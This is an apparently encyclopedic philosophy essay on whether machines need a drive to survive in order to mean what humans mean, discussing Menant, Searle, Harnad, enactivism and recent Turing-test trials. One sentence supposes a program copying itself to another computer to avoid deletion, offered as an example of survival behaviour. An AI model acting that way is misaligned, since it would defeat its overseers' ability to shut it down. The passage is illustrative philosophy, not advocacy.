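# Do artificial agents need a drive to stay alive in order to mean what humans mean?

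## Three senses of meaning and what the question asks

Artificial agents are computer programs and robots that take in information and act on it. Many now produce fluent language, and philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these agents mean anything by it. Some arguments tie meaning to staying alive. Food, heat and poison matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going, and on this view meaning starts with things mattering in this way. A machine with nothing to keep going would have no meanings of its own, however well it talked. Christophe Menant (2013) argues in *Turing Test, Chinese Room Argument, Symbol Grounding Problem. Meanings in Artificial Agents* that a system generates a meaning when it receives information that bears on a constraint, his word for a condition the system has to satisfy, and that the most basic constraint is to stay alive. The enactive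 school in cognitive science, which explains minds through the activity by which living beings sustain themselves, reaches a related conclusion.

Opponents reply that a word is about a thing because of its connections with that thing, and that a machine can have such connections without being alive. Much of the disagreement depends on which sense of "meaning" each writer uses.

### Content, speaker meaning and significance

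The *semantic content* of a word, sentence or thought is what it is about and the conditions under which it is true. "This water is acid" is about particular water, and it is true if that water has a pH below 7. The sentence has the same content even when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes theories that assign contents to the expressions of a language from theories that state the facts that give expressions those contents. One form of the question about machines is whether a need to survive is among those facts.

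*Speaker meaning* is what someone intends to get across by saying something. The usual starting point is Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which holds that a person means something by an utterance if, roughly, they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose someone wants Mr X to believe that another man is too familiar with Mrs X. Grice denied that showing Mr X a photograph of the two would mean anything in this sense, because the photograph would have the same effect if Mr X came across it by accident. A drawing works only if Mr X takes it as an attempt to tell him something. Grice also set aside natural meaning, which doesn't require anyone to intend anything. Red litmus paper means acid in this way, and in Grice's example, "those spots mean measles", the spots cannot mean measles unless the patient has it.

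*Significance* is the way a thing matters, for good or ill, to an agent.

Suppose the water in a lake below an old mine has a pH of 3. A chemist tests a sample in a laboratory and writes "this water is acid" in a report. A swimmer whose eyes are stinging shouts the same words to a friend on the bank. A buoy with a pH probe runs a short program that posts the words to a web page whenever the reading falls below 5.

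The semantic content is the same each time, or near enough, because the same chemical fact about the same lake makes all the sentences true. (The swimmer may know nothing about pH. On many accounts of how words refer, the swimmer's "acid" still picks out acids.)

Speaker meaning already separates the buoy from the chemist and the swimmer. The chemist intends readers to believe that the water is acid, and to believe it because they see that the chemist is telling them so. The swimmer intends the same of the friend and also hopes the friend will stay out of the lake. Grice would not count that hope as part of what the swimmer meant, since it can be fulfilled only through the friend's belief about the water. The buoy's program presumably intends nothing. Grice discussed a similar case, a traffic light changing to red. He found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority,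 meant by the change that the traffic was to stop, but he thought the case still involved some reference to somebody's intentions. For the buoy, those are the intentions of whoever wrote the line of code.

Acid water has significance for the swimmer because it can injure them. It can't injure the chemist through the glass, though it may matter to the chemist out of worry for the village downstream. Acid may also corrode the buoy's probe until the buoy stops working, which is bad for its owners. It is harder to say whether this is bad for the buoy itself. Most of the dispute over artificial needs is about the same question, applied to artificial agents in general.

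A large language model complicates the case of the program, because no engineer writes its sentences. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, 2023) describes the basic training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers to make that token more probable in that context. After a vast number of adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Developers then usually train the model further to converse and follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. To turn the model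 into an agent, they add what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs tools for it and feeds back the results.

A model that receives the buoy's reading will very likely reply that the water is acidic. Nobody composed the reply in advance, so its speaker meaning is no longer easy to trace back to a programmer. None of these steps gives the model an internal condition that it must maintain to continue existing.

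### How human, and how strong a claim

Menant asks whether machines can generate meanings "as humans do", a phrase that can be read more or less strictly. On the least strict reading, the machine's sentences have the same semantic content as a person's. The chemist's and the swimmer's sentences have the same content in this sense, although the acid threatens only the swimmer.

A stricter reading requires the same kind of significance, so acid water would have to be bad for the machine in the sort of way it is bad for the swimmer. How strict this is depends on what counts as the same kind. Menant's simplest example of a creature to which things matter is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that moves away from acid water. Acid water can harm the swimmer too, but it can also spoil the swimmer's afternoon and make the swimmer worry about a friend, so a machine could match the paramecium and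 still fall far short of the swimmer.

Someone might instead require felt experience, such as the sting of the acid. Significance can occur without feeling. A swimmer with numb skin can suffer the same burn without feeling it, and it is far from clear that a paramecium feels anything. The philosopher John Searle linked feeling and content more closely in a 2010 statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that running a program is not by itself sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is being about something). If felt experience is the standard, a drive to survive is at best part of what a machine lacks. But the chemist feels no sting while writing the report and still means "acid".

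The claim about survival also varies in strength. In the strongest version, an agent must be alive to mean what humans mean. A more moderate version requires a need of the agent's own, a condition whose failure is bad for the agent itself, and leaves open whether a machine that is not alive could have one. The weakest version requires only a goal, such as winning at chess. Living things have needs, and an agent with a need has at least one thing to achieve, so anyone who accepts the strongest version presumably accepts the weaker ones too. But showing that meaning requires a goal would not show that it requires life, and a lifeless machine with a real need would refute the strongest version without refuting the moderate one.

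Some of these claims are nearly true by definition. To mean something in Grice's sense is to intend an effect on an audience, and intending an effect is a way of having a goal. Similarly, if significance is mattering for good or ill to an agent, then things must be able to go well or badly for that agent, which is close to saying that it has a need. Semantic content is not tied by definition to life or need, so the claim that an agent must be alive, or must need something, before its words can be about acid requires further argument. So does the claim that a speaker must want to survive as well as to inform.

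This debate also tends to conflate four properties that can occur separately. A *drive to survive* is a disposition to act so as to go on existing. *Homeostasis* keeps internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range a system needs, and it continues while a person sleeps. (A thermostat also regulates temperature, but it does not need the warmth.) A *body with sensors* can be just a camera and some wheels. A *living body* also produces and repairs its own parts. A hunger striker has a living body and working homeostasis but acts against survival. A program that copied itself to a second computer before someone deleted it would show survival behaviour without homeostasis or a body in the usual sense. Evidence that a robot has one of these properties is therefore weak evidence that it has the others.

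### What Turing, Searle and Harnad asked

Menant treats three well-known problems about machines as one question about human-like meaning. Their authors were asking about different things.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

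Language models can now pass the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-party test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona. Without the persona, performance dropped sharply. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to cause the model difficulty. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is about what guessing would produce. By contrast, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the model for a human. But they used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so their result is better evidence of how strict rules affect that model than of what current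 models can do.

These models passed the Turing test without being given a need to stay alive. If meaning what humans mean only required conversing as humans do, the survival claim would already be false. Its defenders must mean something the test does not measure, and in the case of significance they clearly do. A judge can infer content and speaker meaning, rightly or wrongly, from what a player types. But Turing deliberately excluded the body from the game. The interrogator cannot see or touch the players, so they can boast of their strength or heroism, and a machine can type that acid burns its skin, without having to demonstrate any of it.

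Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against inferring understanding from good conversation. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese shapes with other Chinese shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, such as whether a man in a restaurant ate his burnt hamburger. By following the rules, he hands out answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't know what the story is about. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

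This question is about semantic content, and in particular whether whoever produces the sentences grasps it. Significance is hardly relevant. The man in the room is alive and gets hungry, but he still understands no Chinese. So having a drive to survive is not sufficient for grasping what one's sentences are about, though it could still be necessary.

William Rapaport's *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000) separates two arguments in Searle's case. According to the argument from semantics, programs only manipulate symbols by their form, minds have contents, and form alone cannot supply content. According to the argument from biology, cognition is biological and programs are not. Rapaport rejects both, but only the argument from biology resembles the claim that an agent must be alive. Searle's own view was more guarded than that argument. He wrote that he understands English because he is a certain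 sort of organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, but allowed that Martians made of different stuff might understand things too. He compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. He required a machine to have causal powers equal to the brain's, which is different from requiring it to have a need to survive.

Searle also argued that a robot body would not help. If the man were inside a robot, with some of the incoming symbols coming from a television camera and some of the outgoing ones moving the robot's legs, he would understand no more than before.

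The psychologist Stevan Harnad was more hopeful that the senses could give symbols meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how a computer's symbols could have meanings intrinsic to the system, when their meanings seem to depend on those in people's heads. He compared the computer's position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown shapes. He proposed that the system first make analogue copies of the patterns that objects such as horses cast on its sensors. It would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to its detector for those features. It could combine names grounded this way to describe further categories. The scheme requires sensors and learning, but nothing good or bad has to happen to the system when it meets a horse.

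Like Searle, Harnad was asking about semantic content, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that his question stands whether or not the system understands anything. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they raise it again for language models, which compute over vectors where older programs used symbols, and ask how, if at all, vector states can be about things and events in the world. They think Harnad's own solution falls short, because tying the word "horse" to a sensory pattern ties one representation to another and leaves unexplained what makes the pattern represent horses. A need would leave a similar gap. Bleach and acid both sting the eyes, so an agent's need to avoid whatever stings does not by itself determine that its word "acid" is about acids.

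## Menant's argument from constraints to meanings

Menant starts from what a system has to achieve, whereas Harnad started from the senses. He first published his model, the Meaning Generator System, in *The Nature of Meaning. Meaningful Information* in 2003. He observed that dictionaries define meaning by what human minds do with signs, and argued that such definitions will be obscure because nobody understands the human mind. He thought biology offered a firmer basis, so he began with the paramecium, an organism nobody would credit with a mind, and planned to work up to humans afterwards.

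### The paramecium and the chess program

Menant breaks down the paramecium's escape from acid water as follows:

1. The paramecium receives information, because its sensors respond to the level of acid in the water.
2. It is already under a constraint, which is to stay alive.
3. Some process inside it identifies a connection between the information and the constraint: this much acid is incompatible with staying alive. The connection is the meaning.
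4. The meaning helps to determine an action that serves the constraint, and the paramecium swims off.

Menant takes the meaning to be some biological signal inside the paramecium. He describes it in words only for our benefit, and doesn't suppose that the cell thinks in an inner language.

Every meaning is relative to a constraint. A system generates no meaning from information that has no connection with any of its constraints. The same information can also produce different meanings in different systems. For example, a male cicada's call attracts both females looking to mate and predators looking for food. Menant counts two meanings as the same only if the information, the constraint and the connection between them are all the same.

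A chess program can go through the same steps. Suppose it is playing Black, its constraint is to win, and White has just moved the queen to h5, where, with a bishop on c4, it threatens checkmate on f7. The program receives the new position, tries out its possible moves, and works out how White could answer each one. It finds that most of them let White checkmate by taking the pawn on f7, and it scores those moves as losing. This amounts to identifying a connection between the queen on h5 and the constraint. The program then acts, perhaps by pushing a pawn to g6 to block the queen's path.

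Menant accepts that a robot has every part of the model. *Information and Meaning in Life, Humans and Robots* (Menant, 2005) compares a robot and an animal in the same surroundings. Both receive the same information, and Menant regards receiving it and identifying its connection to the constraint as mere data processing. The only difference he finds is the constraint itself. A human designer programs the robot's constraint, whereas the animal's is to stay alive and comes from evolution. Menant calls constraints such as "win chess" and "avoid obstacles" derived because they come from a designer, and he calls the resulting meanings derived as well. The paramecium's constraint and meanings are intrinsic to it.

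Menant's argument depends heavily on what a constraint is. In 2005 he defined it as the set of automatisms, rules, laws and ends that a system must respect to satisfy its nature. He admitted that philosophers had not worked the notion out and that this made his model harder to apply. The definition covers both rules a system cannot break and goals it can fail to reach. A normal chess program cannot break the rules of chess, because its code only generates legal moves, but it can lose. White's queen is a threat only because the program can lose. In *Meaning generation for animals, humans and artificial agents*, Menant (2017) added the missing condition that a constraint is something a system can satisfy or fail to satisfy. This excludes the law of gravity but still includes the goal of winning at chess.

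### The premises

With the model in place, the argument of Menant's 2013 paper goes roughly like this:

1. A meaning is the connection between information that a system receives and a constraint on that system.
2. Human meanings depend on human constraints, such as "stay alive", "look for happiness" and "limit anxiety". A machine without these cannot generate meanings as humans do.
3. A meaning is intrinsic to a system only if the constraint is intrinsic to it, and the constraints in today's machines come from their designers.
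4. Nobody can transfer to a machine something that nobody understands, and nobody understands life or the human mind, from which human constraints come.
5. So today's machines cannot generate human-like meanings.

Menant's case contains two arguments. One concerns where a machine's constraints come from (premise 3), and the other concerns which constraints it has and whether anyone could give it the right ones (premises 2 and 4). Menant presents them as two ways to reach the same conclusion, but a machine could meet one requirement without meeting the other. If a machine developed constraints of its own that were nothing like ours, its meanings would be intrinsic but not human-like. Menant considers this case and says that such machines might think, but not as humans do. If a designer instead managed to install an exact copy of the human constraints, the machine would have the constraints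 that human meanings require, but they would not be its own. It isn't obvious what Menant should say about that case.

The argument also has a gap between premise 4, which is about what people can transfer, and the conclusion, which is about what machines have. To close it, Menant needs to assume that a machine could acquire human constraints only if somebody deliberately put them there.

Premise 2 is hard to assess because nobody has a list of the human constraints. In 2005, Menant suggested some, including valuing one's ego, avoiding frustration, and drives towards life and death. In *Computation on Information, Meaning and Representations. An Evolutionary Approach* (2009), he tried using Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety through love and esteem to fulfilling one's potential, but warned that this was a great simplification. He had already conceded in a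 2004 mailing-list post, *Meaningful Information vs Information*, that his approach applied less clearly to humans than to basic life.

Different human meanings presumably depend on different constraints. To feel insulted, an agent needs something like an ego. The swimmer who shouts about acid water seems to need little beyond what the paramecium has, plus some concern for a friend. Unless we know which constraints support which meanings, we can't tell whether a machine without "limit anxiety" would lack all human meanings or only a few.

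### Whether the definition covers "seven is prime"

Menant's definition works well for acid water but is much harder to apply to a sentence such as "seven is prime". He raised the difficulty himself in 2009, when he asked what constraint a person satisfies by understanding a sentence in a book. He suggested that the reader may want to know more in order to perform better, or may only need a diversion. He didn't choose between these, but proposed keeping the idea that some constraint is always involved and identifying it case by case.

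Suppose a student reads "seven is prime" while revising for an exam, and a bored passenger reads it on a poster in a train. The sentence connects with passing the exam for the student and with having something to think about for the passenger, so by Menant's condition for sameness they have generated different meanings. But they have understood the same thing, which is that no whole number except 1 and 7 divides 7 exactly. That fact has nothing to do with the exam or the boredom, and it makes the sentence true even for someone to whom the sentence makes no difference.

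Menant could reply that the divisors come with the received information. He holds that a meaning combines objective incoming information with something the system constructs. But he defines information as the content of variations of energy in a signal, such as the density of ink on a page, and ink marks are not about numbers until somebody has learned to read them. The reader has to get from the ink to the number seven before the sentence can bear on the exam. Menant's definition assumes this step, which is also the one Searle and Harnad were asking about.

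He could also say that curiosity is a constraint, so any sentence a person understands connects with at least one constraint. This is probably true of people. But if a constraint is this easy to find after the fact, finding one does little to show that understanding required it.

The definition also has difficulty with mistakes. If a harmless chemical triggers the paramecium's acid sensors and the paramecium flees, we would naturally say that it made a mistake. But the chemical has no connection with staying alive, and Menant holds that without such a connection there is no meaning. So the paramecium would have generated no meaning, even though everything inside it happened as it does with real acid. If Menant instead counts any connection that the paramecium's machinery registers, he needs an account of what the machinery is supposed to register, or it could never be wrong. Sentences need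 such an account even more, because people can understand "eight is prime" while knowing that it is false.

Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, avoid most of this trouble by separating semantic content from something close to significance. If a parrot squawks that it is going to mess you up, you understand the words as a threat, which is their *semantic* meaning. You aren't frightened, because the words have no bearing on your safety. How a piece of information bears on your goals is its *foundational* meaning, and this is the only kind that their theory tries to explain. They write it as

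$$M^{A}_{now}(I) = Pr_t(I, \sigma_t, K) \rightarrow G_{t'} \rightarrow Pl_{t''}$$

Here $A$ is the agent and $I$ is the new information. The agent combines $I$ with its model of the current situation, $\sigma$, and its relevant knowledge, $K$, to make predictions, $Pr$. From these it forms new or revised goals, $G$, and then plans, $Pl$. If someone points out a pedestrian to an agent driving a car, the agent may predict a collision from the direction the pedestrian is walking, adopt the goal of avoiding it, and plan to brake. The meaning of the pedestrian is this whole chain, provided the agent can trace the chain back to its top-level goals through reliable knowledge of causes and effects.

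This is close to Menant's model, with prediction and planning filled in. Yet Thórisson and Talevi say it applies equally to natural and laboratory-made agents, and they report a rudimentary working implementation. They let a designer assign an agent its top-level drive, much as a vacuum cleaner is given the purpose of keeping floors clean. So a person can accept something very like Menant's first premise and reject his conclusion. Because the definition alone does not exclude machines, Menant needs his further claims about human constraints and where constraints come from.

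The parrot example also shows that the first premise is plausible as an account of significance but incomplete as an account of semantic content, because it leaves out what the sentence is about. Menant's argument could therefore establish at most that things do not matter to today's machines in the way they matter to us. It would not settle whether a machine's word "seven" can refer to seven.

### Transferring what nobody understands

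Menant's fourth premise relies on the principle that "we cannot transfer something we do not understand", which looks false as a general principle. Brewers kept yeast going from batch to batch for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive. People bred herding and guarding behaviour into dogs without knowing what a gene was. Engineers now train neural networks to translate and converse but can't explain most of what goes on inside them.

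Menant has a decent answer to the example of the brewers and breeders. They started with living things that already had the stay-alive constraint, and they only had to keep it going. Neural networks are a better counterexample, since an untrained network can't translate anything, but translating is an ability, not a constraint. Engineers may not understand how a chess program finds its best moves, but they understand the goal of winning, which they put in themselves.

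A proper counterexample to Menant's principle would be a constraint that arose in matter that had none, without anybody understanding how. The stay-alive constraint arose this way when life began, and Menant himself writes that life came out of matter during evolution. Nobody transferred anything then, so his principle survives if he insists on the word "transfer". But a stay-alive constraint can evidently appear in lifeless matter without anybody understanding it, so a lack of understanding at most prevents people from installing one on purpose.

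Not knowing what life is may also prevent engineers from knowing whether they have given a robot the stay-alive constraint, and this seems to be the most defensible form of the premise. Menant points out that we know which actions serve the constraint, such as keeping healthy and avoiding danger, but not what life is. An engineer could program a robot to perform those actions. Without some theory of what the constraint is, however, the engineer could not show that the robot had it. This is a real problem, but it supports only the conclusion that we couldn't tell whether a machine had human-like meanings, whereas Menant concludes that a machine can't have them.

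His position has also shifted. In 2003 he chose the paramecium because science understands life better than it understands the human mind. In 2013 he wrote that no machine could have the paramecium's constraint because the nature of life is a mystery. These claims are compatible, since science might understand life better than the mind and still not understand it well. But Menant understood the constraint well enough to define meaning with it and to say what would satisfy it. He doesn't explain what else someone would need to know to build a machine that has it.

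Menant then proposes a way around his own premise. People can manipulate life without knowing its nature, so researchers who don't understand the stay-alive constraint might still extend it from a living thing into an artificial agent, instead of writing one from scratch. If this worked, the premise would apply only to machines with no living parts. Menant expects that even then the machine would have an animal's constraints and not yet a human's.

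### What happened when machines took the Turing test

Menant also argued in 2013 that a computer cannot understand the Turing test's questions or answers as humans do, and therefore "It cannot pass the TT". In 2017 he repeated that the AI of the time would fail.

Menant concedes in the same 2013 paper that imitation "can be almost perfect" and can make us believe that machines generate human-like meanings. But an interrogator in Turing's game can judge a machine only by its imitation, so a machine that imitates people almost perfectly should pass or come very close. Menant also says that Searle is right, and in Menant's summary of the Chinese room, a computer following the rules would pass the test. It would be odd for Searle to object that good conversation doesn't prove understanding if no program could pass the test.

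Menant is probably using "pass" in two senses. He takes the test to be about generating meanings, so a machine without human constraints that fooled every interrogator would not, in his view, really have passed. On this reading his claim is consistent, but no conversation could count against it. In *Introduction to a Systemic Theory of Meaning*, Menant (2020) makes the safer claim that his model, used with the Turing test, shows why today's computers cannot think as humans do.

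Machines have now passed the Turing test in the ordinary sense. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a trial that GPT-4.5 passed. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom an interrogator had to identify. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human, said how confident they were and gave their reasons. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

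The researchers told each language model in its prompt that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. Some prompts added the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators could not pick out even ELIZA, a good score for a language model would mean little. The researchers later ran 396 games of a full fifteen minutes with 205 other people from Prolific, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

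The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
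| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators were no better than chance at telling it from a person. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human significantly more often than chance. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen don't think this reliance on a persona undermines the result, since any AI system needs instructions of some kind. But Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, suggested that the models may be worse at working out for themselves what would make them seem human.

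Results from other trials are mixed. In the Finnish trial, *Cultural Competence in Context* also recorded judges' opinions during each game. Of these 178 assessments, 37% were right, 39% were wrong and the rest were undecided, so the judges did no better during the games than at the end. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews an earlier and easier game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted with a single partner for two minutes. They identified the partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% when it was a bot. Speech has proved harder to imitate. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation systems, and judges took none of them for human more than about 38% of the time in English or Chinese. They judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

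Menant's claim that computers would fail may well have been true of the machines he wrote about in 2013 and 2017, since nobody had reported a pass under standard rules at the time. But he said they would fail because they lacked human constraints, and if GPT-4.5 lacks them too, a machine can evidently pass without them. The failure of the speaking systems doesn't help him much either, because an unconvincing voice is poor evidence of a missing need.

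The human players' results are a further problem for detecting constraints through conversation. These players all had to stay alive, and presumably had any other constraints Menant would add, but when they played against GPT-4.5 with its persona, interrogators usually judged the machine to be the human. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a machine can do this better than a real person. Interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in half the games, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine. The researchers suggest this is because the models' training text contains so much about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

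None of this shows that the models generate human-like meanings in Menant's sense, and his model readily describes what happened. The system receives a question while under a constraint to convince the interrogator that it is human, and it produces a reply that helps meet that constraint. The constraint is derived, because Jones and Bergen wrote it into the prompt.

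## Staying alive as the origin of what matters to an organism

Menant takes the paramecium's stay-alive constraint as a starting point and traces it to evolution, but he doesn't explain why being alive should make anything good or bad for the cell. Enactivists try to explain this. Many of them build on Hans Jonas, a philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger and began writing about the nature of organisms in the 1950s.

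### Metabolism and self-production

Jonas started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, an organism lasts by replacing its matter. A cell takes in food, turns some of it into parts of itself and expels waste, so its molecules come and go while the cell persists. If this exchange stopped for good, the cell would die. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) quote Jonas's description of organisms as "things whose existence is their own achievement".

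Jonas thought this gave an organism both a freedom and a problem. No particular bit of matter is essential to it, but it has to keep finding more or it will die. Enactivists call this condition *precariousness*. Jonas argued that because of it, even the simplest organism is concerned with its own continuation and has a perspective on its surroundings.

Weber and Varela combined Jonas's idea with a theory that Francisco Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana had developed in the early 1970s. The theory defines living things by *autopoiesis*, which means that a system continuously produces the parts and boundary that make it up. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, gives Varela's simplified definition, which has three conditions: the system has a boundary that lets some things through, reactions inside the boundary produce the boundary,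 and these reactions also regenerate the system's components. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can go on making membrane and more enzymes. A car factory isn't autopoietic because it makes cars rather than its own machinery and walls.

At first Maturana and Varela denied that such a system has any purpose. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that they described living systems as purposeless machines and left talk of goals to outside observers. Varela later changed his mind. His article with Andreas Weber, which came out after his death, argues roughly as follows:

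1. An organism that produces itself has an identity that it can keep or lose. Its continued existence therefore sets a norm, by which some things are good for it and others are bad.
2. The organism evaluates what it encounters by this norm, for example by taking in sugar and moving away from a poison.
3. So the organism has a point of view, from which its surroundings are no longer neutral.

Enactivists call this activity *sense-making*. The philosopher Evan Thompson illustrates it with bacteria that feed on sucrose. In a passage that Villalobos and Ward (2015) quote in *Living Systems*, he points out that sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it.

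This gives a reason, missing from Menant's model, to call the stay-alive constraint the system's own. A cell keeps itself in existence by working to meet that constraint, and it ceases to exist if it fails, whereas a chess program remains the same program however many games it loses.

However, the argument explains only significance. Sucrose can be good for a bacterium even if no state of the bacterium is true or false. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend a rival form of enactivism, object that saying simple organisms create meanings blurs this distinction. As Kee explains, they accept that a simple creature can direct its responses at things in the world, but they think that content, which can be true or false, arrives only with language and culture.

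### Getting worse before dying

Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that autopoiesis provides only an all-or-nothing norm, since a system either produces itself or it doesn't. Someone falling off a cliff is still producing their own cells as well as ever, so by this norm nothing is wrong until they hit the ground. Similarly, an organism that is ill, tired or hungry is doing no worse by this norm than one that is well, as long as it survives.

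To repair the account, Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the capacity of a system to detect that it is nearing the limits of its survival and to act before it reaches them. Autopoiesis only requires that an organism not reach those limits. An adaptive organism also responds differently depending on whether it is moving toward or away from the nearest limit, and when it is close and getting closer, it does something that tends to move it away. García-Valdecasas notes that Di Paolo wanted to arrive at such capacities in purely descriptive terms, without assuming the purposes he was trying to explain.

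A bacterium that produced itself but couldn't regulate anything would drift through the water, absorb whatever sugar reached it, and die if the sugar ran out. Until then, it would behave the same in poor water as in rich water. A real swimming bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which the sugar is increasing, then swims forward. It does this while it still has enough sugar to live on. So some water is better than other water for the swimming bacterium, even when all of it is good enough to survive in.

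Adaptivity also explains why some responses are mistakes, which is hard to do with Menant's definition. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it can't use as food. On Di Paolo's view this is a mistake, because it uses energy and brings no nourishment. But the sensors involved detect chemicals outside the cell, not how close the cell is to starving, so a response can be only loosely connected to survival. An enactivist could say that responding to a rough sign of danger is enough to be adaptive, but then quite simple machinery might qualify. If the organism instead has to monitor its own condition, swimming towards sugar may not qualify.

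### Whether self-maintenance can supply a norm

A critic can accept this biology and still ask why it makes anything good or bad for the organism. Villalobos and Ward raise this problem using the example of a candle flame. Oxygen keeps the flame burning, while nitrogen makes no difference to it, and the flame in turn changes the mixture of gases around it. Yet nobody thinks that the flame seeks oxygen or that oxygen is valuable to it.

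Villalobos and Ward criticise Thompson's claim that an organism gets a perspective from the circular organisation of its activity. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. Villalobos and Ward reply that a circle, unlike an arrow, doesn't point at anything, so nothing in this loop singles out sugar as what the rest is aimed at. Interacting with some things and not others isn't enough either, since a flame does that, and so does the water in a mug of tea, which absorbs material from the leaves but not from the bag. Perhaps circularity and selectivity together produce a perspective, but if neither does so alone, enactivists need to explain why the combination should.

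Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity out of their discussion, but it does separate the bacterium from the candle. A flame burning low does nothing to get more wax. However, engineers could build a flame that behaved adaptively. In many gas heaters, a pilot flame heats a sensor whose current holds the gas valve open, so the flame already helps maintain its own supply. Adding a part that opened the valve wider whenever the flame weakened would make the flame part of a system that acted before the flame went out, but it still seems implausible that the gas would matter to it.

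Enactivists can answer that a cell makes its own equipment, whereas the flame did not make the valve or the sensor, and that concern requires both self-production and adaptivity. The difference is real, but a critic can still ask why making one's own equipment should turn a useful response into a concern.

García-Valdecasas objects that a system can produce itself without there being a beneficiary. He describes a set of molecules in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set keeps producing itself, but nobody benefits, because the only result is more molecules. Maturana and Varela did not count such sets as autopoietic, because the sets don't make their own boundaries. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela wanted to define life by its processes rather than its materials.

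García-Valdecasas has a similar complaint about the *organisational account* of the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who hold that a part of an organism has a function because it helps to maintain the whole that maintains it. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulating the blood, and he argues that only the benefit to the organism makes circulation the heart's function. The example is a weak objection, because the organisational account can exclude heart attacks on the ground that they do nothing to maintain the organism. His more general question, why it is *good* for the organism that its parts maintain it, is harder to answer.

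García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who starts from the fact that self-organising processes tend to use up whatever drives them. Deacon imagines a set of molecules that speed up one another's production and make a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest, and it encloses the molecules before they exhaust their raw materials. If something breaks the shell, the reactions start again and build a new one. Each process stops the other from running to completion, and García-Valdecasas considers the beneficiary to be the whole that they preserve.

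Deacon's system is more unified than a flame and can repair itself, but its workings are just as mechanical. Anyone who doubts that oxygen is good for a flame can also doubt that an intact shell is good for the molecules in this system. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the organisational account, arguing that self-maintaining, self-determining organisation is enough to make purpose part of the natural world. The two sides largely agree about how cells work, but disagree about whether a full description of those workings leaves out the fact that something is at stake for the cell.

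### The reply from lived experience

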